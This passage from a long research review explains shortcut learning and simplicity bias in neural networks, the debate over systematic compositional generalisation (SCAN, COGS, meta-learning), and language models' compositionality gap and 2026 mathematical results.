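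Nagarajan and colleagues find a related effect without adding noise. Classifying more images by their real content requires larger weights, probably because a larger collection contains more difficult cases. Using the shortcut for the majority and the real content for a few exceptions therefore requires smaller weights than using the real content for everything. Both accounts predict the pattern Puli and colleagues saw, with near-perfect training accuracy on the exceptions but poor accuracy on new ones. When they changed the loss so that it no longer favoured ever larger margins, the same linear model reached nearly perfect test accuracy. This supports their explanation for the linear case, though a network could memorise many things in a real photograph besides noise.

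### Simplicity, starvation and availability

In the worked example, the shortcut had an advantage because it was larger. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why a cue has this kind of advantage in a real network.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) attribute the preference for shortcuts to their simplicity. They measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify by that feature alone. A feature that is negative for one class and positive for the other needs one piece. A "slab" feature, where the classes alternate in five or seven bands, needs four or six.

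The researchers trained networks on data with one simple feature and many slab features, each of which perfectly predicted the label. The networks used only the simple feature, even when there were 249 slab features. Shuffling the values of all the slab features between examples did not affect the predictions, whereas shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks to guessing. The same happened with images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, with a zero always above a car and a one always above a truck. Four standard networks classified these images by the digit and ignored the photograph, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

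In another test, the simple feature alone allowed only 95% accuracy, while any one of the seven-band slabs allowed 100%. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on held-out data. When the simple feature was removed, they learned the slabs and scored 100%. The preference for the simple feature therefore lowered even the ordinary held-out score, and a wide search over training settings did not fix this.

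These experiments use artificial features because, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, there is no general, rigorous definition of a feature in natural data. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their findings apply more widely. Simplicity in their sense also cannot explain the worked example, because one straight cut is enough for either feature. According to the position paper *Position* (2026), networks learn simple statistics, such as the average image of each class, before more complex ones, but they may just be learning the most frequent patterns first, and these may happen to be simple in natural data.

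Gradient starvation is an account of why the better feature does not catch up. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term. Once a network classifies an example confidently by one feature, that example hardly affects the weights, so the network learns little from it about its other features. In the worked example with a learning rate of 1, each ordinary example's push on the core weight falls from 0.5 to 0.016 after one step. Pezeshki and colleagues give a precise definition, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens for two interacting features of unequal strength in a simplified model of a wide network.

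They tested the idea on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, by training networks to tell blond from dark hair. Only 0.85% of the training pictures showed blond men. A network trained normally had an average accuracy of 94.6% but classified only 40.4% of the blond men correctly. Adding a penalty on large output scores, which keeps the network from becoming so confident that examples stop affecting its training, raised this to 83.2% and lowered the average to 91.6%. On Colored MNIST, a network trained with the same penalty still learned the colours but also learned the digits. This fits well with the theory that networks fail because they haven't learned the other feature, not because they have learned the shortcut.

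The penalty may work for a reason other than the one the starvation theory gives. Puli and colleagues show that it also works in their linear problem, where an assumption behind that theory fails, and they attribute its effect to the more even margins it produces. Recent theory still supports some form of competition between features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a small network that must combine two inputs to follow the intended rule, but can also use a single spurious input that predicts the label less reliably. The spurious feature competes with the intended one and eventually suppresses it. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports the same competition in images, between a few broad variations in brightness and a large amount of fine detail.

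That paper also describes evidence that gradients don't fully explain the preference for simple solutions. Other researchers found the same preference in training methods that use no gradients. They suggest that simple solutions take up far more of the space of possible weights, so almost any search is likely to end at one.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. The other accounts tend to mix the two. The researchers generated data in which they could set both properties, and compared each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. The comparison matters because the best classifier may itself use the shortcut to some extent.

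When two features were equally predictive, the networks relied too much on the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they preferred a feature that was right 85% of the time to one that was right 90% of the time. This bias was stronger in deeper networks. In simple images where the colours of a circle and a square indicated the label, a network favoured the larger shape even when its colour was less predictive.

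The effect also appears in photographs. In the waterbird data, the researchers kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and varied how predictive the background was. The networks relied on the background much more than the best classifier would. Their accuracy on birds against the wrong background improved when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of background or took away the background's colour. Because these changes leave the bird as predictive as before, the improvement is the most direct evidence that availability matters in realistic images. Availability may also help explain why networks rely on backgrounds in general, since backgrounds usually fill more of the picture than the animal does.

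Hermann and colleagues found almost no bias in linear models, which seems to contradict the worked example. The difference probably comes from the data. Their two classes overlap, so the loss has a minimum at finite weights, which a linear model can reach by giving a larger feature a smaller weight. In the worked example, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so the result depends on how far training has progressed.

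Predictivity and availability are also hard to separate outside such experiments. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that its measure of a shortcut's availability rose with the correlation between the shortcut and the label. In the waterbird data, the measure could miss a second shortcut that the network learned after the first.

### The same bias helps on familiar data

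*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes a large body of work arguing that the preference for simple functions keeps large networks from overfitting. In one study it cites, strengthening this preference improved performance on image tasks. Pezeshki and colleagues suspect that starvation helps in the same way. If the strongest features in the training data are also reliable in deployment, a network does better without the weaker ones, which may be chance patterns in the sample.

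*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) explains both effects by treating learning as compression. The learner minimises the total number of bits needed to describe its rule and the labels that the rule gets wrong. Suppose a shortcut is right 90% of the time, so that recording where it fails takes about 0.47 bits per example. If the intended rule makes no errors but takes 1,000 more bits to describe, the shortcut gives the shorter total description up to about 2,100 examples, and the intended rule does beyond that.

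The theory therefore predicts that more data can move a network from a simple shortcut to a complex intended feature. When the unreliable cue is the complex one, it predicts that more data can move the network towards that cue, because a small data set does not justify the added complexity of learning it. Networks followed the predicted sequence on a partly artificial benchmark. Simplicity bias is thus hard to call good or bad in general. It helps when the simple features are the ones that will remain reliable, and the training data do not show which features will.

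The bias towards simple functions can also be strong enough to prevent learning. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a study in which researchers constructed noisy data sets that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, failed to learn because of this bias.

### How training choices change the outcome

The same network can learn different rules from the same data if the training settings change. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared two optimisers, the procedures that use gradients to update a network's weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) learns the dominant feature first, whereas Muon, a newer optimiser, learns features more evenly. The researchers added a misleading pixel to pictures of digits. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature, and Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

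Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied the learning rate in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. In most of their experiments, they trained every network until it classified all its training examples correctly, then tested it on data where the misleading cue no longer predicted the label. Test accuracy generally rose with the learning rate until the steps became so large that training broke down. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across learning rates for some of their networks. The CelebA figures come from a network pretrained on ImageNet and are for the group of people it classified least accurately.

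| Network | Intended feature and misleading cue | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Left digit; brighter right digit | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| ResNet-18 | Digit; its colour | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Photographed object; digit beside it | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| Swin Transformer | CelebA attribute; correlated attribute | 40.9% | 48.2% |
| Fully connected network | Photographed object; digit beside it | 35.2% | 35.4% |

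The gains varied widely. They tended to be larger in more powerful networks, and a simple fully connected network hardly benefited in the last case. Changing the batch size (the number of examples per training step) or penalising large weights sometimes helped nearly as much.

Barsbey and colleagues think that large steps reduce reliance on shortcuts by making the network confidently wrong about the exceptions. The worked example shows how this could happen. With a learning rate of 1, the exceptions are only 10% of the data but supply 87% of the second update to the core weight, and the shortcut's weight falls from 1.20 to 0.96. With a learning rate of 0.1, they supply 14%, and the shortcut's weight keeps rising. A small network reaches the same solution at either rate, but a large one trained in small steps can memorise the exceptions before they weaken its reliance on the shortcut.

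In the experiments, networks did better on the test data if the exceptions had at some point accounted for a larger share of the training loss. This correlation does not prove the mechanism. Puli and colleagues had suggested instead that large learning rates keep margins from growing too uneven. Barsbey and colleagues checked this on two data sets and found the opposite, slightly in one and very clearly in the other.

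Held-out validation would barely reveal these differences. Barsbey and colleagues used digits in ten colours, with colour matching digit in 97.5% of the training examples. Suppose ResNet-18 classified every matching example correctly at both learning rates, and a tenth of the test examples matched by chance. Its test accuracies of 68.3% and 91.5% then imply that it classified about 65% and 91% of the non-matching examples correctly. On a random held-out split of the original data, the two versions would score about 99.1% and 99.8%.

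## Can neural networks learn to combine familiar parts in new ways?

A neural network can use words correctly in familiar sentences and still make mistakes when the same words appear in a new arrangement. Researchers have disagreed since the 1980s about whether this weakness is inherent to neural networks.

### The argument from systematicity

Connectionism is the view that the mind works like a neural network, with many simple units joined by adjustable weights. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that this cannot be the right account of thinking, mainly because thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think a given thought can also think certain related ones. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, give the example "Ann introduced Bill to Claire". Everyone who understands this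 sentence also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann", and a theory of the mind should explain why nobody understands only one of them.

This is easy to explain in a symbolic system, which stores thoughts as formulas. The system might represent the first sentence as I(a, b, c), where I is the relation of introducing and a, b and c stand for Ann, Bill and Claire. Any system that can build this formula has the symbols and the means of arranging them, so it can also build I(b, c, a). It can also draw the same kinds of inference from both formulas. Replacing a with a variable in the first gives "someone introduced Bill to Claire", and the same operation works on every formula of this form. In a connectionist network, the sentence may correspond to a pattern of activity in which Ann, Bill and Claire are not separate parts. In that case, a network that can represent the sentence is not guaranteed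 to be able to represent the rearranged one.

The argument is about what each kind of system does by default. A programmer could write a symbolic system in which Ann can only be the introducer, but this would take an extra rule, whereas making a network systematic takes extra work.

According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, the connectionist Paul Smolensky accepted that point but not the conclusion. He proposed networks that represent each role in a sentence, and each thing that fills a role, as a vector (a list of numbers). The networks bind a thing to its role by multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. Suppose that Ann is (2, 5), Bill is (1, 3), the one who sees is (1, 0) and the one who is seen is (0, 1). Binding each person to their role and adding the results represents "Ann saw Bill" as a grid of numbers with the columns (2, 5) and (1, 3). "Bill saw Ann" is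 the same grid with its columns swapped, so a network built to form one can form the other.

*Systematicity redux* describes a dilemma for this reply. If connectionism cannot explain systematicity, it fails as a theory of thought. If it explains systematicity by building a symbolic system out of network units, it is not an alternative to the symbolic theory. Fodor and Pylyshyn were willing to accept networks as a description of how the brain implements a symbolic mind.

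Fodor and Pylyshyn never claimed that a network could not behave systematically. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A system that lists all four would behave perfectly, but nothing about a list explains why it contains all four rather than three. Vegner, De Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, point out that existing benchmarks mostly test behaviour, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn were arguing about representations. Someone deciding whether to use a model cares mainly about behaviour, but an explanation of that behaviour would give them a reason to expect the model to behave correctly on combinations that nobody has tested.

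### SCAN

Lake and Baroni designed SCAN as a behavioural test in which a network has to translate written commands into sequences of actions. The commands draw on 13 words and the sequences draw on six actions.

| Command | Correct actions |
|---|---|
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| turn left twice | LTURN LTURN |
| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |
| jump around right | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP |
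| run left after walk twice | WALK WALK LTURN RUN |

The rules generate 20,910 commands, each with exactly one correct answer. Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions of recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, and trained each version five times.

They first split the commands at random, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. The best network got 99.8% of the test commands right. Another got about 93% right after training on only 4% of the commands. Even with only 2% of the commands in training, every test command without "and" or "after" had also appeared in training, as had each half of every test command joined by those words. These familiar pieces appeared eight times on average.

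For the second test, the training set contained all 16,990 commands that need up to 22 actions, and the test set contained the other 3,920, which need 24 to 48. The best network on this test scored 20.8%. The network that did best across all the experiments scored 13.8%, and nearly all its correct answers were among the shortest sequences in the test set. The networks failed partly because they stopped too early. When the researchers gave the best network the correct length of each answer, its score rose to 60.2%, but it still got most of the longest sequences wrong.

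The third test is the closest to the "dax twice" example. The researchers trained the networks on "jump" only by itself, although it made up about 10% of the training presentations, and on the other verbs in every kind of command. They then tested the networks on commands such as "jump twice", and the best network got 1.2% right. When they did the same with "turn left", the best score was 90.3%. Their explanation is that left turns also occurred in the answers to many other training commands, such as "walk left", whereas the action JUMP occurred only in answer to "jump" by itself.

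The successes with "turn left" were also odd. One typical network made 45 errors, all on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. It handled "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left". Someone who had learned the rule for "and" would not make this pattern of mistakes.

Lake and Baroni acknowledged that a network might have too little evidence that "jump" is the same sort of word as "walk", so they added some composed "jump" commands to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining commands was 38.3% with eight added, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. The networks could learn to combine "jump" with other words, but gradually and from many examples, whereas a learner that knew the rule would need very few.

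Better training removed some of this difficulty. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiments but used a validation set to decide when to stop training. With eight composed examples, their networks scored between 88% and 99%. They also showed that a network can do well on parts of SCAN with a very simple method. They cut the connection that feeds a network's previous output into its next step, so that it could do little more than translate the command piece by piece, in order. They then tested networks with and without this connection on SCAN and on a reversed version, in which the network receives the actions and must produce a command.

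| Test | SCAN, full network | SCAN, cut network | Reversed, full network | Reversed, cut network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 51.2% |
| "Turn left" | 59.1% | 90.8% | 55.9% | 16.9% |
| "Jump" | 12.5% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| "Jump" with eight composed examples | 88.0% | 99.0% | 21.9% | 3.2% |

The reversed task requires a network to remember its earlier outputs. The actions WALK JUMP can come from "walk and jump" or "jump after walk". Either answer counts as correct, but a network that has begun with "walk" must continue with "and". The cut network beat the full one on two of the SCAN tests but did much worse on the reversed versions of both. A high SCAN score is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to compose. However, both networks failed on the original "jump" test.

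Changes to the architecture can also help with "jump". In *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021) raised a transformer's score from 3.4% to 43.0% with two modifications, one of which let it learn to give distant words less influence. The modified network was no better at translating German into English from plentiful data, but it did better when training data were scarce and when French sentences paired familiar nouns and adjectives in new ways. The skill that SCAN measures may therefore matter most when the training data do not cover the cases a model will be used on.

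### COGS, CFQ and gSCAN

Later benchmarks used richer language. In COGS, a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) describes two kinds of test in COGS. In a lexical test, a familiar word takes a new position. For example, "hedgehog" is always the subject in training, but the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog". In a structural test, a whole type of phrase takes a new position. For example, phrases like "on the plate" appear only in the object in training ("Noah ate the cake on the plate") but in the subject in the test ("The pizza in the oven burned"). Several studies found the lexical tests fairly easy for transformers and the structural tests very hard.

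*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019) introduced CFQ, a large set of questions in ordinary language, and a way to measure how well a train-test split tests composition. The measure compares how often each basic element, and each combination of elements, occurs in the training and test sets. A good split keeps the first difference small and the second large, so the test questions combine familiar parts in unfamiliar ways.

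SCAN's commands mean the same thing everywhere, but many real instructions depend on the situation. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) presents gSCAN, in which an agent carries out commands in a grid of coloured shapes. The same circle may be "small" in one scene and "large" in another. A standard network got 97.7% right on a random split. It scored 35.0% when "small" referred to a circle of a size that no training command had called small, and zero when the target lay to the south-west, a direction missing from the training data. After 50 examples of "cautiously", it applied the word correctly in 4.6% of new cases. But it scored 92.5% when it had to infer how to push a heavy object from having pulled one. A technique that had worked well on SCAN greatly improved only the result on red squares.

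### Training on many small languages

In 2023, the designers of SCAN argued that the right kind of practice could make a standard network systematic. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, call their method meta-learning for compositionality. It trains a network on thousands of small languages instead of one:

1. A program invents a language with seven made-up words. Four stand for colours, and three are functions that repeat or rearrange the colours next to them.
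2. The program produces example phrases with their meanings, along with new phrases as queries.
3. The network, a small transformer with 1.4 million weights, receives the examples and a query together as one input and answers with a sequence of colours.
4. Training adjusts the weights to make the right answer more likely, and the network moves on to another language. There are 100,000 such episodes.
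5. For the test, the researchers freeze the weights and present a language with rules that did not occur together in training.

Because words change their meaning from one language to the next, memorising what "dax" means does not help the network. It must learn to infer meanings from the examples it is given.

In one version of the test language, "dax" is red, "wif" is green and "lug" is blue. "Dax fep" means red red red, "wif blicket dax" means green red green, and "dax kiki lug" means blue red. The query "wif blicket dax kiki lug" means blue green red green, because "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after. One colour word appears only on its own in the examples, like "jump" in SCAN.

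Lake and Baroni gave this test to 25 people, who saw 14 examples and answered 10 queries. Their answers followed the rules 80.7% of the time. The most systematic of the trained networks got every query right when it gave its most probable answer. When the researchers drew answers at random according to the network's probabilities, 82.4% were right. The network also made some human-like mistakes, such as translating every word into exactly one colour. This similarity is less impressive than the network's accuracy, because the researchers had included such mistakes in its training at about the rate people made them.

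A related procedure, which shuffled the meanings of words during training, cut the error rate on the "jump" test from 99.27% for an ordinarily trained transformer to 0.22%. On the lexical tests of COGS, the error rate fell from 6.08% to 0.87%. But the network got every item wrong in SCAN's test of longer sequences and in the three structural tests of COGS. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the query is new, but does not enable a standard network to generalise beyond that range.

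Lake and Baroni claimed to have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, but Goodale and Mascarenhas disagree. Their first objection is that the 2023 work concerns behaviour and doesn't explain why a network trained this way must be systematic. Lake and Baroni had aimed instead to match people. They cite critics of Fodor and Pylyshyn who hold that human thought is less rule-like than the argument assumes, and their own participants departed from the rules in about a fifth of their answers.

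Goodale and Mascarenhas also tested the behaviour of the network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on rule-following answers. They kept the original examples, replaced the query with 100 randomly generated ones, and tried each query with every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 queries correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some and 25 under none.

One of the network's failures was on a query that differed by one word from a query it could answer. With "surround" and "thrice" standing in for the made-up function words, it could answer "blue surround blue after blue thrice", where blue is the colour that had occurred only by itself. When the first colour was a different one, as in "red surround blue after blue thrice", the network was right about 46% of the time, or 70% if an alternative reading of the phrase is also counted as correct. The correct answer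 is six colours long, well within the range used in training. Accuracy also ranged from 16% when yellow was the colour that had occurred only by itself to 62% when it was green, although the choice of colour should make no difference.

In correspondence with the critics, Brenden Lake suggested shuffling the order of the examples. This raised accuracy on the query to 64%, or 86% with the alternative reading, but the order should not have mattered either.

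Every function in the training languages had produced between two and eight colours. The network could not learn a new function that repeated a colour nine times, or once, which only requires leaving the colour as it is. It failed to copy such answers even when they were among the examples in its input. Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained a new network without functions that produced four colours. It could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, although its training had included functions that produced three and five.

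The failures with one and nine repetitions fit the limit that Lake and Baroni had described. The failures on the random queries are more damaging, because they occurred in the language that was supposed to demonstrate systematicity. It is still unclear how people would do on these queries, since no participant in the 2023 experiment saw them. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would not fail in the same way, which is plausible for repeating something four times but less certain for the longer queries.

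Meta-learning has produced similar successes elsewhere. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that a network trained this way learned to handle combinations of colours and animals missing from its examples. The evidence suggests that practice can make a standard network much more systematic on problems like those it practised, but it has not produced a general rule that the network applies wherever the rule holds.

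### What would be a fair test?

A network's failure is informative only if its training data could have taught it the rule. Chaabouni and colleagues point out that nothing in SCAN's training data forces "jump twice" to mean JUMP JUMP. People expect that meaning because they assume that "twice" works the same way with every verb.

*Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (2019) proposes a formal standard that counts a split as fair if a simple compositional learner can learn the task perfectly from the training data. Moisio and colleagues describe this learner as essentially a lookup table that stores how each operation acts on each kind of input in the training data. The "hedgehog" test is fair by this standard because other nouns of the same form occur as objects in training, but the "pizza in the oven" test is unfair because no training sentence has a subject of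 that form.

Moisio and colleagues consider the standard too strict and blame the training data for the networks' failures on structural tests. COGS has many different nouns but very few ways of building a noun phrase, so training on it does little to teach a network that all noun phrases can go in the same places. When the researchers added other ways of building noun phrases to the training data, transformers did better on the structural test. In over a hundred variants of SCAN, greater variety helped equally with new words and new structures. This is good evidence against the idea that transformers inherently cannot generalise to new structures. The researchers also found that the CFQ measure, the difference in combinations between training and test data, did not explain which tests were hard.

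A network's success is informative only if it could not have succeeded in an easier way, such as by having seen the combination before. Peng, Uselis and colleagues, in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, checked this for models that match pictures to captions. On artificial data, accuracy fell steadily as the test included more combinations missing from training.

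A fair test also has to specify which ability it measures. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, separate five questions that researchers often merge:

- Can the model recombine known parts?
- Can it handle longer inputs than it saw in training?
- Does its answer stay the same when a synonym replaces a word?
- Does it work out the meaning of smaller phrases before larger ones?
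- Does it apply a general rule even to exceptions, as children do when they say "goed"?

They also point out that any model that succeeds on new inputs must be recombining something, so the useful question is whether it uses the parts and rules that people think underlie the data.

In *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) argue that current tests are too easy in other respects. In many, the parts hardly affect one another, and the input already states which actions to take and in what order. Many also use sequence length as the main measure of difficulty. In their own task, TranSGrid, a network is given two six-by-six boards of digits and must produce a series of moves that turns the first into the second. Any series that does this counts as correct. Each move shifts a row or column, swaps it with its neighbour, or rotates a small block, so later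 moves can undo or hide the effects of earlier ones.

They trained seven transformers on 30 million examples. The table shows how often the largest one solved four sets of problems, with a single answer and with eight attempts:

| Problems | One answer | Eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out test | 79.6% | 80.2% |
| TranSGrid | 55.3% | 61.6% |
| TranSGrid with moves on separate parts of the board | 78.4% | 79.9% |
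| TranSGrid with all but the last move given | 65.3% | 78.4% |

The gap between the first two rows also appeared on problems no longer than those in training, so problem length does not explain it. The third row shows that the network could combine as many moves as before when the moves did not interfere. This supports the criticism of tests like SCAN, in which the parts rarely interact.

The evidence about stating the actions in advance is more mixed. Qi and colleagues describe performance as returning to roughly the level of the held-out test, but the largest network reached that level only when allowed eight attempts. With a single answer, it still failed on about a third of the problems when only one move was missing. Finding the right series of moves is therefore only part of the difficulty, and the network may also fail to track how the interacting moves change the board. TranSGrid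 also requires searching through a very large number of possible solutions. Someone who knew exactly what every move does could still fail to find a series of twelve, so a low score alone does not show that a network has failed to learn how the moves combine.

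## Do current large language models generalise systematically?

The recurrent networks that failed on SCAN were trained only on SCAN, whereas a large language model has already been trained on vast amounts of text and code before it is given a SCAN command. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli et al., 2022) showed that a well-designed prompt was then enough to largely solve the benchmark. The prompt's 14 worked examples showed OpenAI's code-davinci-002 how to split a long command into shorter ones and translate them in order, using earlier answers to build later ones. The model translated at least 99% of the commands correctly, even in the test of longer sequences that Lake and Baroni's networks had failed. It got only 16% right when the examples showed step-by-step reasoning but did not split the command first.

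SCAN had been public for years, so the model may have seen parts of it in training, but given the 16% result, this alone would probably not have been enough. People chose how to split the commands when they wrote the prompt, so the success depended on both the network and the prompt.

Later results need the same care, because "model" can refer to very different things. It can mean a bare network that must answer straight away, a reasoning model that first writes out intermediate steps it can read back, or a larger system that may also run code, call copies of the network, check its work with other software or take directions from a person. A network that cannot combine two facts on its own may do so easily inside such a system.

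### Proofs of open theorems

By late 2026, AI had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. A proof combines known definitions, theorems and rules of inference, often in a very long sequence, and one wrong step can invalidate it. Proofs of these theorems cannot have been in the training data.

OpenAI reported in May 2026 that one of its models had disproved the unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) covers the company's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In October the company released 722 manuscripts at once, which Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).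 Later that month, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), it proved the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture concerns turning a needle in as little space as possible.

In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community certified it within a day.

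What produced each result varied greatly. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI on the August results. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how Alpöge and Claude divided their work.

| Result | What produced it |
|---|---|
| Unit-distance conjecture, May | A general-purpose reasoning model, with no added program for searching through proof strategies |
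| Ten results, August | One model, using text worth about $2,000 at commercial rates; people then wrote the manuscripts with its help |
| Navier–Stokes, September | Roughly 10,000 agents, at a cost of millions of dollars |
| 722 manuscripts, October | One model, mostly with a single prompt per problem and an average of three hours of computing per solution |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Claude, with a mathematician who steered it towards a promising approach |

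The May and October results come closest to testing a network on its own, though even in those the model reasoned at length before answering. The achievements on Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis came from a system rather than a network alone.

These proofs show that language models can do more than repeat combinations close to those in their training data. They are weaker evidence of systematicity, because solving some problems does not show that the model could also handle closely related combinations. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems for the October release, and its manuscripts fall into 372 families. The failures are weak evidence against the model, since most mathematicians would have failed too. They also do not show whether the model lacked an idea or made a mistake in combining steps that it could have handled in another arrangement. Proof checkers can also hide errors,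 because a system that discards every invalid step may make many mistakes and still produce a correct proof.

### The compositionality gap

Models can also fail to combine facts when answering much simpler questions. A model may correctly answer that John Boyne wrote *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* and that John Boyne was born in 1971, but give the wrong year when asked when the book's author was born. The compositionality gap is the share of questions a model gets wrong among those for which it gets each step right separately.

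Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap on four tasks of 100 questions each. The tasks were to translate a word's opposite into Spanish, add 100 to a number and double the result, name the capital of the country that a park is in, and give the birth year of a book's author. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and a new input.

| Models compared | Gap in the first | Gap in the second |
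|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with 1 billion and 405 billion weights | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2 with 1 billion and 32 billion weights | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

The Llama and OLMo results are for networks working without written reasoning or tools. Larger models did better, but with diminishing returns, and the gap was no smaller for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 with 405 billion weights than for Llama 3 with 70 billion. The reasoning models could write down the author's name before looking for the year, which probably explains much of their advantage. Khandelwal and Pavlick are reluctant to say why o4-mini did so much better, because OpenAI does not publish how the model works and it may also be able to use tools. Every model in the table now has much stronger successors, so the percentages only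 describe models as of 2025.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out a common explanation for the gap in bare networks. A transformer usually retrieves facts in its early layers. Once those layers have produced "John Boyne", only later layers remain, and these have not learned to look up a fact from an internal representation of a person.

Khandelwal and Pavlick also investigated how a network gets such questions right. They examined Llama 3 with 3 billion weights using the logit lens, a method that translates the network's internal state after each layer into the words it most resembles. They found two routes to a correct answer:

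- On the compositional route, the intermediate step appears first. When the task is to turn "bogus" into "auténtico", the English opposite, "authentic", typically surfaces in the middle layers before the Spanish word does.
- On the direct route, it never appears. The network gives the birth year of a film's director with no detectable trace of the director.

Of the answers, 82% showed either a strong trace of the intermediate step or almost none. The network represents words as lists of numbers, and the direct route, which leaves almost no trace, was more common for tasks where roughly the same change to those numbers leads from every input to its answer. How well a task fitted this description accounted for about 65% of the variation between tasks in the strength of the trace. Accuracy was only weakly related to the route.

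The logit lens can miss information that a network stores in another form. But a second decoding method and experiments that interfered with the intermediate representations gave similar results, so the direct route is probably real. A network that goes straight from film to year resembles the system that Goodale and Mascarenhas imagined, which behaves perfectly because it lists every sentence. The network may give the right year for every film in its training data, but if it then learned who had directed a new film, it might not be able to supply the year.

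He, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small transformer, rather than a full language model, could combine newly learned facts. Its layers share weights, so a fact available to an early layer is also available to a later one. They invented 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts linking them. They trained the network on all the facts separately, but on two-step questions built from only 95% of them. After very long training, it could also answer two-step questions about the other 5%.

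They then taught the network 2,000 new facts. It could soon combine a new fact in the first step with an old one in the second. When the second step required a new fact, it found the right intermediate entity but not the answer. It had learned a method that worked for the facts it had practised with, but it needed more practice to use new facts in the second step.

Another version of the network, trained on a different selection of two-step questions, did comparably well on the original test of unseen combinations of old facts, but it answered without going through the intermediate entity. It memorised the new facts but could not reason with them at all. The original test did not reveal this difference between the networks.

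Examples in the prompt do not always help a bare network combine skills. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 12 open models tasks that used symbols with invented meanings. An asterisk meant replacing words with their opposites, and a hash sign meant swapping two words, so "* Rich Humble #" should become "Proud Poor". Adding examples of the combined task raised accuracy. Adding examples of the separate skills usually lowered it, and Llama-13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5% as the number of examples per skill rose from 2 to 30. The models often carried out only one of the two operations, apparently because they matched the question's symbols to those in the single-skill examples. Most of these models were already old when the paper appeared.

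### Longer and altered problems

Much of the public argument over whether language models reason or match patterns goes back to papers from 2023 to 2025. The models they tested are now obsolete, but the disputes about what such tests measure are still relevant.

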